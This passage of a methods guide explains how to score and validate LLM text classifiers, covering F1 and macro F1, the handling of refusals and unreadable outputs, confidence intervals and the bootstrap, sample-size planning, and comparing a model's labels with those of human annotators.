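The sample contains two bars. The model found both but also labeled six other businesses as bars, which gives that category an F1 of 0.40. The mean of the other three F1 scores is 0.94. If the model had labeled one of the two bars as "other", that single payee would have lowered macro F1 from 0.80 to 0.76. The next section covers the sampling error of such figures. The low score points to a real problem, since most of the businesses the model labeled as bars were something else. But two bars are far too few to tell how many bars the model would find in the full collection.

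The same thing happens on a larger scale when a codebook has many rare categories. Tichý and colleagues tested models on 18th-century letters in which each word has one of 139 grammatical tags. The best accuracy was about 97 percent and the best macro F1 was about 87 percent, mainly because many tags were rare.

A codebook category may also be missing from the sample. Suppose the newspaper codebook had a fourth category, sport, and none of the 500 articles belonged to it. By default, scikit-learn averages over every label that appears in either the reference labels or the model's output. If the model never assigned "sport", scikit-learn would leave the category out of the average without warning. If the model assigned it even once, the category would enter the average with an F1 of 0. Neither result measures how well the model classifies sports articles, so the researcher should report the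 category as untested or find some examples to label.

Labels that the model invents have the same effect. Suppose the model had written "defence" for one of the 14 security articles it had labelled "economy". The label would be wrong either way, but the software would count four categories, one with an F1 of 0, and macro F1 would fall from 0.806 to 0.605. Giving the function the list of three valid labels prevents this. The article still counts as a missed security article, and macro F1 is 0.807.

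Tichý and colleagues saw this effect when models had to give the dictionary form of Old English words. They added a program that checked each answer against a dictionary and, where necessary, corrected it or asked the model to try again. Across 13 runs, the median gain was 6.5 percentage points in accuracy and 20.5 in macro F1. They attribute part of the difference to removing invented words, each of which had counted as a separate category.

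### Refusals and unreadable outputs

Sometimes an LLM's output contains no usable label because it is a refusal, names two categories or breaks the required format. The code that reads the output needs a rule for these cases, and rules differ. In its simplest setup, *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests models on checking formal mathematics, accepts an output only if it consists solely of one valid label. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) asks for the answer in a marked box and, if there is no valid boxed answer, takes the last label word anywhere in the output. In the newspaper task, that fallback would read "health, not economy" as economy.

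How often a model fails to give a usable label depends on the model. In the tests in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), most models gave one almost every time. But the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 failed on 34 percent of the texts in a fake-news task, and a much larger version failed on 7 to 8 percent in two politeness tasks. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), where each case involved several answers, found almost no invalid answers from a Qwen model. With a Llama model, between 2 and 15 percent of cases contained at least one invalid answer, depending on the dataset and the answer format.

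Dropping the texts that the model fails to label inflates the score if it tends to fail on those it would have got wrong. Suppose the model had refused to label 12 of the 22 security articles it got wrong (eight it called economy and four it called health). It would still have 440 correct labels.

| Treatment of the 12 refusals | Accuracy | Security recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.902 | 0.737 | 0.847 |
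| Counted as misses | 0.880 | 0.560 | 0.814 |

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, scored only the valid outputs of three 2023 models. In identifying the framing of news headlines, Google's PaLM2 had the highest accuracy, at 0.62, followed by ChatGPT at 0.61. But PaLM2 gave a valid answer only about 20 percent of the time, partly because it often refused to answer, while ChatGPT gave one about 94 percent of the time. If invalid outputs had counted as wrong, PaLM2's accuracy would have been roughly 0.13 and ChatGPT's 0.57.

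Refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at models asked to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language. For almost every model, the refused posts were more toxic than the average post. Labelling is a different task, but a hate-speech classifier with the same tendency would refuse to label some of the clearest examples of hate speech.

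Published studies handle invalid outputs in several ways. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts them as wrong so that a model cannot raise its score by skipping hard questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports results with invalid outputs excluded and with them counted as failures. *Hate Personified* (2024) multiplies the score by the share of usable outputs. In the newspaper example, this would give 0.847 × 488/500 = 0.827, which is higher than 0.814 because all the refusals fall in one small category. *LeanReviewBench* leaves failures out of precision, recall and F1 but keeps them in the denominator of accuracy, so its F1 and accuracy can be computed on different sets of texts.

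How to score texts for which the model gave no readable label depends on what will happen to such texts in the full collection. If people will label them by hand, the score can be computed on the valid outputs alone, provided that the researcher also reports how many valid outputs there were. If the texts will be missing from the analysis, they should count as misses. Fang and colleagues recommend software that forces the output into a fixed format, which prevents most unreadable answers. The label may still be wrong, however, and a model that would otherwise have refused may give an arbitrary one.

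### Several labels per text, and ordered labels

Some codebooks allow more than one label per text. The article about a hospital's deficit could then count as both economy and health. Each category becomes a separate yes/no question with its own counts. If people chose both labels and the model chose only health, the article is a true positive for health and a false negative for economy. Macro F1 is still the mean of the category scores, but micro F1 no longer equals accuracy. Strict accuracy counts a text as correct only if its whole set of labels matches. scikit-learn can also compute an F1 for each text and average over the texts. That average shows how well the model labels a typical text, but it can be high even if the model never finds one of the categories.

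F1 is a poor fit for ordered categories, such as the 0 to 2 scale for study goals, because it treats mislabeling a 0 as a 2 as no worse than mislabeling it as a 1. For such scales, Fang and colleagues prefer weighted versions of kappa or alpha, which penalize the larger error more.

Their example shows why it also helps to look at the direction of the errors. In a first trial with ten conversations, the model matched the expert's score on three and was one point too high on the other seven. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.22, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.69 because a constant shift does not affect correlation. The model's explanations showed that it was giving credit for goals being measurable and actionable, which were not part of the rubric's definition of specificity. After several revisions of the prompt, alpha rose to 0.89.

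### Why scores from different collections do not compare

Precision depends on how common a category is, even if the model behaves in exactly the same way. It can be written in terms of recall, the category's share of the texts, and the false positive rate, which is the share of texts outside the category that the model wrongly puts there:

precision = (recall × share) / (recall × share + false positive rate × (1 − share))

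For security, recall is 0.56 and the false positive rate is 11/450, or 0.024. Security makes up 10 percent of the 500 articles, and its precision is 0.718, as computed earlier. If it made up only 4 percent of an archive and these two rates stayed the same, precision would be 0.49, because there would be fewer security articles to find and more other articles to mislabel. F1 for security would fall from 0.629 to 0.522. If economy and health stayed in the same proportion to each other, macro F1 would fall from 0.806 to 0.780, while accuracy would rise from 0.88 to 0.90.

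The effect is much larger for very rare categories. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) uses a hypothetical classifier that finds 60 percent of the texts in a category and wrongly assigns 0.1 percent of all other texts to it. By the formula above, its precision is 99.8 percent if half the texts belong to the category and 37.5 percent if one in a thousand does.

*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes the common practice of keeping every example of a rare category in a test set and discarding most of the others. It warns that precision and F1 computed directly on such a set are misleading. The remedy is to recalculate precision using the category's real-world share.

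How good a given F1 is also depends on how common the category is. A model that labels every text "yes" has an F1 of 0.67 if half the texts belong to the category and 0.08 if 4 percent do. An F1 of 0.65 is therefore slightly worse than labeling everything "yes" in the first case and much better in the second.

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes recalculating F1 for a fixed reference share of positives, so that results from different datasets can be compared. Researchers still use this calibrated F1, for example in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). The correction assumes that the model's recall and false positive rate are the same in each dataset, but they may differ because security stories in a tabloid could be easier or harder to recognise than those in a financial newspaper.

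### Alternatives to F1

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of the categories' recalls. Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement from the previous section, can treat the model as one labeller and the reference as the other. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has the same numerator as kappa, accuracy minus chance agreement, but a different denominator:

MCC = (accuracy − chance agreement) / √[(1 − sum of squared model shares) × (1 − sum of squared reference shares)]

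The shares are the proportions of texts in each category according to the model and the reference. In the example, chance agreement is 0.468.

| Measure | Security at 10 percent | Security at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| Macro F1 | 0.806 | 0.780 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| MCC | 0.775 | 0.799 |

Only balanced accuracy stays the same, because recall is computed within each category. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for it on these grounds in *Balanced Accuracy*. They focus on LLM judges, which classify other models' responses, for example as safe or unsafe, so that researchers can compare how often each model breaks the rules. If one model's true violation rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, the judge will on average measure a difference of 10 × (recall − false positive rate) points. With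 two categories, balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as recall − false positive rate.

In an example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A finds 76 percent of them with a precision of 0.32, and judge B finds 57 percent with a precision of 0.41. Balanced accuracy is higher for A (0.81 versus 0.75), but macro F1 is higher for B (0.71 versus 0.68). Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because the differences it measures between models are about 61 percent of their real size, compared with 49 percent for B.

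Which judge is better depends on the purpose. Judge A flags 196 responses and judge B flags 116, so B comes closer to the true number of 83. B would also waste less time if someone had to read every flagged response. Balanced accuracy leaves out precision, so a model can score well on it even when most of the texts it puts in a rare category belong elsewhere.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations of using each measure to choose the best of three judges. The choice was correct 75 percent of the time with balanced accuracy, 71 percent with macro F1 and 62 percent with F1. But the simulation drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. The differences might be smaller among judges good enough to consider using. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that with several categories, a rare and poorly labelled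 one can make balanced accuracy unstable, which is equally true of macro F1.

They reject kappa because they consider a correction for chance irrelevant when the truth is known. That objection is weak when no fact determines the correct category and the reference label is just another reading of the text. Researchers can also use kappa to compare how well the model agrees with human coders and how well the coders agree with each other, provided both figures come from the same texts. But kappa changes with category frequency and, as Opitz shows, can rise after an additional error.

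MCC shares both drawbacks. Opitz quotes a 2020 comparison by Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, which concluded that all scientific communities should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1 for yes/no tasks. In those tasks, MCC uses all four cells of the matrix, whereas F1 does not. With more than two categories, Opitz finds MCC harder to interpret than kappa, and its denominator raises the scores of models that use the categories unevenly. MCC and kappa are almost identical in the newspaper example, so there is little reason to report both.

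Macro F1 is a reasonable headline figure for most text classification studies, as long as they also report precision and recall for every category. Kappa is useful for comparing the classifier with the human labellers, and balanced accuracy for comparing results between collections of texts.

None of these measures accounts for how serious an error is. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) gives the example of a factory that must sort components into long-lasting and short-lived ones. Classifier A is right 62 percent of the time and classifier B 75 percent, and B scores better on most common measures. But B wrongly labels 18 percent of all components as long-lasting, compared with 15 percent for A. If that error costs more than about five times as much as the opposite one, A is the cheaper classifier. A researcher who uses a model to find security articles for close reading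 faces a similar choice, since a false positive adds a few minutes of reading but a missed article never enters the study.

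## Confidence intervals and the number of labelled texts needed

The macro F1 of 0.806 in the newspaper example was computed on 500 articles. Another random draw of 500 from the same archive would give a somewhat different score, even if the model labelled every article the same way. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the score on the whole archive. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals should contain the true score in about 95% of repeated samples. The actual percentage is called the method's coverage, and for some common methods it is well below 95%.

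Many studies report no confidence interval. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, searched a psychology database for articles that used LLMs and reported either F1 or both precision and recall. Fewer than half of those articles gave any measure of uncertainty.

### An interval for one proportion

The model found 28 of the 50 security articles, so recall is 0.56. The textbook confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed proportion and n is the number of texts it is based on. It gives a reasonable range here, 0.42 to 0.70, but it fails when n is small or p is close to 1. If the model had found all 50 articles, the interval would be 1 to 1, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

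Anglin simulated a classifier with a true recall of 0.95 and 20 texts in the category. The Wald interval contained the true recall only 66 percent of the time. Such a classifier finds all 20 texts in about 36 percent of samples, and the interval then shrinks to a single point.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If x is the number of texts found, it is:

(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

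For 28 out of 50, the Wilson interval is 0.42 to 0.69. Wilson's formula has roughly the effect of adding two hits and two misses to the data, which pulls the interval towards 0.5 when there are few texts. The Agresti-Coull interval adds exactly two of each and then applies Wald's formula. Anglin recommends Agresti-Coull as a default because it is simple, but considers Wilson's interval equally reasonable.

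The sample size that matters for a confidence interval is the number of texts in the score's denominator. Recall for security is calculated from 50 articles and precision from 39, with an interval of 0.56 to 0.83 for precision. Accuracy is calculated from all 500 and has an interval of 0.85 to 0.91.

### A formula for macro F1

F1 is not a simple proportion, so Wilson's formula does not apply to it. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, derived a formula for large samples with the delta method, which works out how much a score changes when the counts behind it change slightly. The calculation can go text by text. Let k be the number of categories and let T be the number of reference labels plus the number of model labels in a category, which is 50 + 39 = 89 for security. Each text then gets a value d:

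- If the model correctly put the text in category i, d = 2(1 − F1ᵢ) / (k × Tᵢ).
- If the reference label is i and the model's label is j, d = −(F1ᵢ/Tᵢ + F1ⱼ/Tⱼ) / k.

The standard error of macro F1 is the square root of the sum of all the d² values. It is 0.024 in the newspaper example. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

| Score | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
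| F1, economy | 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| F1, health | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| F1, security | 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.75 |
| Macro F1 | 0.81 | 0.76 to 0.85 |

The security category accounts for most of the uncertainty in macro F1. Human labellers, the model or both assigned it to 61 articles, which make up 12 percent of the sample but contribute 88 percent of the sum of d². Labelling more economy articles would hardly narrow the confidence interval.

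Takahashi and colleagues give an example with 100 cases, seven of them in the smallest category. Macro F1 is 0.69 with an interval of 0.56 to 0.82, while micro F1 is 0.87 with an interval of 0.80 to 0.94. They also simulated a task in which one category held 80 percent of the cases and two others held 10 percent each. The macro F1 interval contained the true value 79 percent of the time with 25 cases, 91 percent with 100 and 94 percent with 500. The formula is therefore safe for a sample like the 500 articles but too optimistic for a small pilot.

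Researchers working in Python can use the *confidenceinterval* library, as *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* did for its F1 scores. For yes/no tasks, there are also methods designed for smaller samples. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, adapted Wilson's approach to F1 and got better coverage and shorter intervals than the older formulas. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, shortened the intervals further for classifiers with high recall and low precision, but their method does not yet cover macro F1.

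### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling from the labelled texts:

1. Draw 500 articles at random from the 500, returning each one before the next draw. Some articles will appear several times and others not at all. Each keeps its reference label and its model label.
2. Compute macro F1 on the drawn articles.
3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 10,000.
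4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Resampling takes only seconds, and the model does not have to label anything again. With 500 articles, the interval is close to the formula's 0.76 to 0.85. The same steps work for kappa, balanced accuracy or any other score. If the researcher drew the sample by predicted label, they should resample within each predicted-label group and keep the weights.

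Very rare categories can be missing from some resamples. In the data-journalism example from the previous section, only two of the 168 payees were bars, so about 13 percent of resamples would contain no bars. If the software drops a missing category from the average, macro F1 jumps because the weakest score is gone. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of clinical forecasting, fixes the list of categories in advance and gives a missing one an F1 of zero. *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026), which tests methods for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, resamples within each category so that none can disappear.

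The bootstrap also fails when the model makes no errors in a small category. If it labels five out of five texts correctly, every resample also has perfect recall, so the bootstrap interval is 1 to 1. Wilson's interval for the same result is 0.57 to 1.

Anglin adjusts the bootstrap by adding one true positive, one false positive, one false negative and one true negative to the data before resampling. In simulations where the category made up 10 percent of the texts, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90 percent coverage for F1 with samples of 30 to 100 texts. The adjusted version almost always had about 95 percent coverage.

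André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared interval methods on 24 medical imaging tasks, with 19 models per task, and found the ordinary percentile bootstrap the most robust across settings. This is compatible with Anglin's less favourable result, because Anglin concentrated on small counts and high scores, where the method is weakest. André and colleagues also found that averaging over categories makes intervals less reliable. Accuracy needed about 50 cases to reach 94 percent coverage, while balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. Most of the worst failures involved unbalanced test sets.

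These intervals treat the reference labels and the model's output as fixed. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark of court opinions, states that its bootstrap intervals leave out variation between runs.

### Texts that come from the same source

Suppose the researcher had chosen 25 newspapers and drawn 20 articles from each. If the model copes well with some papers' style and badly with others', 20 articles from one paper provide less information than 20 from different papers. The design effect measures the loss:

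design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

B is the number of texts per source, and ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between sources. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9, so the 500 articles give about as much precision as 172 independent ones.

The bootstrap can account for texts that share a source by drawing whole sources, such as newspapers, and keeping all the texts from each. *AnnoCaseLaw* resamples whole court opinions in this way, and *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* resamples patients. In Anglin's simulations, resampling whole people was enough when each person had written about three texts. With about 30 texts per person, the researcher also had to resample each chosen person's texts, and intervals that ignored who wrote each text had only about 65 percent coverage.

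Hong, Lim and Bae's *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) found even lower coverage for macro F1, between 36 and 44 percent, in simulations where each source had 100 to 300 very similar items. Coverage was 91 to 95 percent with their own formula, which adds up the errors by source before computing the variance. Their scenario is extreme for text classification, but validating on a few long interviews could come close to it.

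Researchers usually don't need this adjustment if they draw articles at random from the whole archive and want to describe only that archive. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from a simulated collection, about 2.6 per person, the ordinary intervals had about 95 percent coverage. The adjustment matters if researchers first select a few sources, or want to apply the classifier to sources outside the collection.

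### Comparing two models or prompts

It is tempting to compute an interval for each model and to treat the difference as real only if the intervals do not overlap. This test misses real differences. Each interval allows for the chance of drawing unusually hard or easy texts, but both models label the same texts, so a hard sample lowers both scores and much of that luck cancels out in the difference. Even with two separate samples the rule would be too strict. Two equally wide 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.)

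McNemar's test compares the accuracy of two classifiers on the same texts, using only the texts that one got right and the other got wrong. If the classifiers are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the correct one on any of these texts. Suppose a new prompt for the newspaper task labels 455 of the 500 articles correctly, up from 440. The confidence intervals overlap, at 0.88 to 0.93 for the new prompt and 0.85 to 0.91 for the old one. If the new prompt corrected 25 errors and introduced 10, the p-value is 0.017. If it corrected 50 and introduced 35, the accuracies and their intervals are the same, but the p-value is 0.13.

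*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (Ali, Ahmed and Azim, 2026) tested how well models choose among five medical specialties for 546 patient descriptions. Gemini 3.6 Flash was right on 90.3 percent (confidence interval 87.5 to 92.5) and Grok 4.5 on 88.3 percent (85.3 to 90.7). Only Gemini was right on 17 descriptions and only Grok on six, which gives a p-value of 0.035 for the difference even though the intervals overlap widely. But this was one of four comparisons, and each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. After Holm's correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.104, so Ali and colleagues do not count the difference as established.

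A paired bootstrap can compare two models' macro F1, which McNemar's test cannot do because it treats all errors alike. The bootstrap draws one resample of texts, computes both models' macro F1 on it and records the difference, then repeats this thousands of times. The percentiles of the differences form the interval, and an interval that excludes zero is evidence of a real difference. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, reports a bootstrap interval for the average difference alongside McNemar's test. The interval is usually more informative than a verdict on statistical significance. In one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), two versions of McNemar's test gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 on the same data, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

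A confidence interval that includes zero does not show that two models are equally good. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared a model with three billion parameters to one with seven billion and found an interval of −0.010 to 0.050 for the difference in F1. The data are consistent with the smaller model being anywhere from one point worse to five points better. For researchers who want to switch to a cheaper model, Hong and colleagues recommend a non-inferiority test. They decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable, for example two points, and accept the cheaper model if the lower end of the interval stays above −0.02.

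Tests on small samples often miss large differences between classifiers. Hsu and colleagues calculated an 87 percent chance of detecting a difference between F1 scores of 0.615 and 0.720 with 250 texts, 100 of them in the category, but only a 47 percent chance with 100 texts, 40 of them in the category. They assume that the two classifiers' errors are unrelated. Two prompts for the same model usually make many of the same errors, and a paired test would then be more likely to detect the difference.

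### Reporting the best of many

As in the earlier example of choosing among 20 prompts, the best of several scores tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If k prompts are equally good, the best score exceeds the true one on average by about:

c × standard error × √(1 − r)

The factor c is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20, and r is the correlation between the prompts' scores across samples. For the 500 newspaper articles, with a standard error of 0.024, the best score from 20 unrelated prompts would overstate macro F1 by about 4.6 points. A correlation of 0.8 is more realistic for variants of one prompt and would reduce the overstatement to about 2 points. An ordinary confidence interval around the best score does not correct this, because it is centred on the overstated value.

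*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in software that writes and selects prompts automatically. On one task, the software's own scores overstated the improvement over the starting prompt by 5.5 points when it selected prompts using a small set of texts, and by 0.7 points when it used a larger set.

Cross-validation, which divides the texts into parts and tests on each in turn, does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues explain that it helps when researchers retrain the model for each part, but a fixed LLM with a fixed prompt would normally give each text the same label whichever part it is in. The chosen prompt still needs a final score on the separate test set. Statistical corrections can reduce the inflation, but they cannot identify the best model when several are nearly tied. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated two models with true success rates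 of 50 and 50.5 percent on 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, six times the true difference.

### Planning the number of texts

For a single proportion, the required number of texts follows from Wald's formula, solved for n:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (half-width)²

If the researcher expects a recall of about 0.8 and wants to know it to within 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025 = 246 texts whose reference label is the category in question. If security makes up 10 percent of the archive, people have to label about 2,460 randomly drawn articles to find that many, or about 6,150 if it makes up 4 percent. Because the number of security articles in a random sample varies by chance, it takes about 2,700 articles to be 95 percent sure of getting 246 when the share is 10 percent.

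Anglin's table, based on the Agresti-Coull interval, gives nearly the same figure and shows how the requirement changes:

| Expected recall | Texts in the category for ±0.05 | For ±0.075 | For ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 320 | 140 | 78 |
| 0.80 | 245 | 108 | 61 |
| 0.90 | 145 | 69 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 93 | 48 | 31 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many labelled texts. For many studies, ±0.10 is a sensible compromise, since it requires about 610 randomly sampled articles, compared with 2,460 for ±0.05. Sampling more heavily from articles that are likely to concern security can reduce the number further.

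For macro F1, the researcher can use the standard error from a pilot to estimate how many labelled texts are needed. The 500 newspaper articles gave an interval of ±0.048, so reaching ±0.025 would take about (0.048/0.025)² × 500, or 1,800 articles. If the aim is only to show that the classifier meets a minimum standard, fewer articles may be enough. By the formula in Hong and colleagues, about 580 articles would give an 80 percent chance of showing that macro F1 exceeds 0.75 if its true value is 0.806.

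When texts come from a limited number of sources, adding sources is better than taking more texts from each. In Anglin's example of 400 texts, with a true score of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.1, the interval is ±0.043 with 10 texts per person and ±0.093 with 50.

### The sizes that recent validations used

Recent test sets are often large enough to estimate overall accuracy but too small to estimate performance on their rarest category. Tichý and colleagues used 115 examples to test how well models identify the function of the word "like" in conversation, and 318 for a task on adverbial clauses. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) used 200 news texts in four categories. The table gives the Wilson intervals for samples of these sizes, assuming an accuracy of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80 in the smallest category.

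| Test set | Texts | Interval for accuracy | Smallest category | Interval for its recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tichý and colleagues, "like" | 115 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 5 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* | 200 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 43 | 0.66 to 0.89 |
| Tichý and colleagues, clauses | 318 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 21 | 0.59 to 0.92 |
| Ali and colleagues | 546 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 81 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

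The best accuracy on the "like" task was around 95 percent, which would have a confidence interval of about 89 to 98 percent. This accuracy is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of many runs, and Tichý and colleagues warn that selecting the most accurate run can overstate a model's performance. Each example accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, so a narrow lead, such as Claude Fable 5.1's over GPT-6 Astra on this task, may reflect a difference of very few examples. The smallest category has five examples, while the others have 20 to 40 each, so misclassifying one of those five would lower macro F1 by about 2 points.

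The largest of their tasks has 10,662 film-review snippets, enough to measure an accuracy of 0.90 to within 0.6 percentage points. But each snippet's reference label comes automatically from the rating of the whole review, so a critical sentence from a favourable review is labelled positive. A larger sample would not reduce these labelling errors.

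## Interpreting the score when human labellers disagree

The macro F1 of 0.806 in the newspaper example counts every mismatch as the model's error, even where the labellers made a mistake or both labels are reasonable. On many tasks, even an excellent model therefore cannot score 1.

### What errors in the reference labels do to the score

Suppose for now that every text has one correct label. There are two equally common categories, the model is right 95 percent of the time, and the reference labels are right 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that a text the labellers got wrong is no harder than others for the model. The model and the reference agree when both are right or both are wrong:

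agreement = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The model appears to make errors on 14 percent of the texts, nearly three times its real error rate. Even a perfect model would score only 0.90.

Labelling errors can lower F1 more when a category is rare. Suppose 400 of 10,000 articles are about security. If the labellers miss 10 percent of these and wrongly add 1 percent of the others, they label 360 + 96 = 456 articles as security. Measured against those labels, a model that finds exactly the right 400 articles has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.84. If half the articles were about security, the same error rates would give a perfect model an F1 of 0.94.

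The score rises when the model and the labellers make the same errors, as can happen when sarcasm or missing context misleads both. If all of the model's errors in the first example fell on texts that the labellers also got wrong, agreement would be 0.95 instead of 0.86. A less accurate model, right only 90 percent of the time, would score 1 if it made exactly the same mistakes as the labellers.

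Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that errors in the reference can lower or raise the measured accuracy, depending on whether the two tests err on the same patients. Comparisons between two new tests are usually more reliable. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests' error rates was strongly biased only when one test shared its errors with the reference and the other did not. A comparison of two LLMs would meet this condition if the labellers had seen suggestions from one of them.

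With two categories and independent errors, the calculation also works backwards. If r is the accuracy of the reference labels:

model accuracy = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

An agreement of 0.86 implies a model accuracy of 0.95 if r is 0.90, but only 0.90 if r is 0.95. If r is 0.85, the implied accuracy is 1.01, which is impossible, so either at least one assumption is wrong or agreement in the sample was unusually high by chance. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of software that detects strokes in head scans, repeated this kind of correction for a range of assumed error rates because the researchers could not measure how well their scan readers had agreed. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single corrected score, but the correction still depends on the errors being independent.

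### Comparing the model with another labeller

Researchers can avoid guessing r by scoring a second person's labels against the first person's. In the earlier example of 200 articles, A put 48 in the security category, B put 42 there, and 30 articles were in both sets. The F1 between them is 2 × 30 / (48 + 42) = 0.67. Either person can serve as the reference, because swapping them swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. A model with an F1 of 0.65 against A's labels therefore does almost as well as B, even though its score is well below 1.

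The model's score and the human score it is compared with have to come from the same kind of comparison. Suppose that three labellers are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors and two categories. Any two of them agree on 82 percent of the texts. Their majority vote is right 97 percent of the time, so a fourth labeller of the same quality would agree with it on 88 percent. A model as good as the labellers would therefore look six points better if the researcher scored it against the majority but compared the labellers in pairs. Scoring each labeller against a majority that includes their own vote gives 91 percent, which makes the labellers look too good. The fair method is to set one labeller aside, score both that person and the model against the remaining labellers, and repeat this for each labeller.

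Several studies of people's conversations with chatbots report both kinds of agreement, though few follow this method. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labelled messages for signs such as suicidal thoughts. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) classified topics and how users relate to the chatbot. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) classified students' requests in an AI course, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task.

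| Study | Measure | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* | Kappa | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Raw agreement | 83.8 percent | 76.8 percent |
| *The StudyChat Dataset*, broad labels | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| *The StudyChat Dataset*, specific labels | Kappa | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Kappa | 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.12 |

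In the first two studies, the researchers scored the model against a majority label or one settled by a third person, so the model's real shortfall is probably larger than the table shows. In the student study, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on the broad labels while refining the instructions. Four annotators who later labelled new conversations without further discussion reached only 0.58, so 0.91 would have been an unfairly high standard for the model.

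In the last row, one of the two labellers agreed slightly more with the model than with the other labeller, but a kappa of 0.29 is still weak. Much of the disagreement between the two labellers was over conversations with no real task, such as a user who only wrote "Hi". A codebook rule could settle these cases, and it would make sense to add one before judging the model.

This comparison isn't possible with a single labeller. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, one author labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's labels. (A 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues has the same title.) The model's labels for whether a conversation concerned work, coursework or personal matters had an accuracy of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.82 against the author's. The two differed on roughly 23 of 194 conversations, including 15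 that the author labelled personal and the model labelled work. The paper attributes these to real overlap between the categories, which is plausible, but only a second labeller could show whether people also disagree there.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test. It gives a yes or no answer to whether a researcher may use the model instead of recruiting another labeller. The test needs at least three labellers, and 50 to 100 texts are usually enough. It works as follows:

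1. Set one labeller, A, aside. For each text, compute the share of the other labellers who agree with the model and the share who agree with A.
2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as A's, and give A a point if A's share is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Average the points over all texts. The model's average is the estimated probability that it represents the other labellers at least as well as A does.
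4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's average is higher than A's average minus a margin, ε.
5. Repeat these steps for every labeller and correct the p-values for multiple testing.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the labellers.

The margin favours the model because the model costs less than a human labeller. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained labellers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

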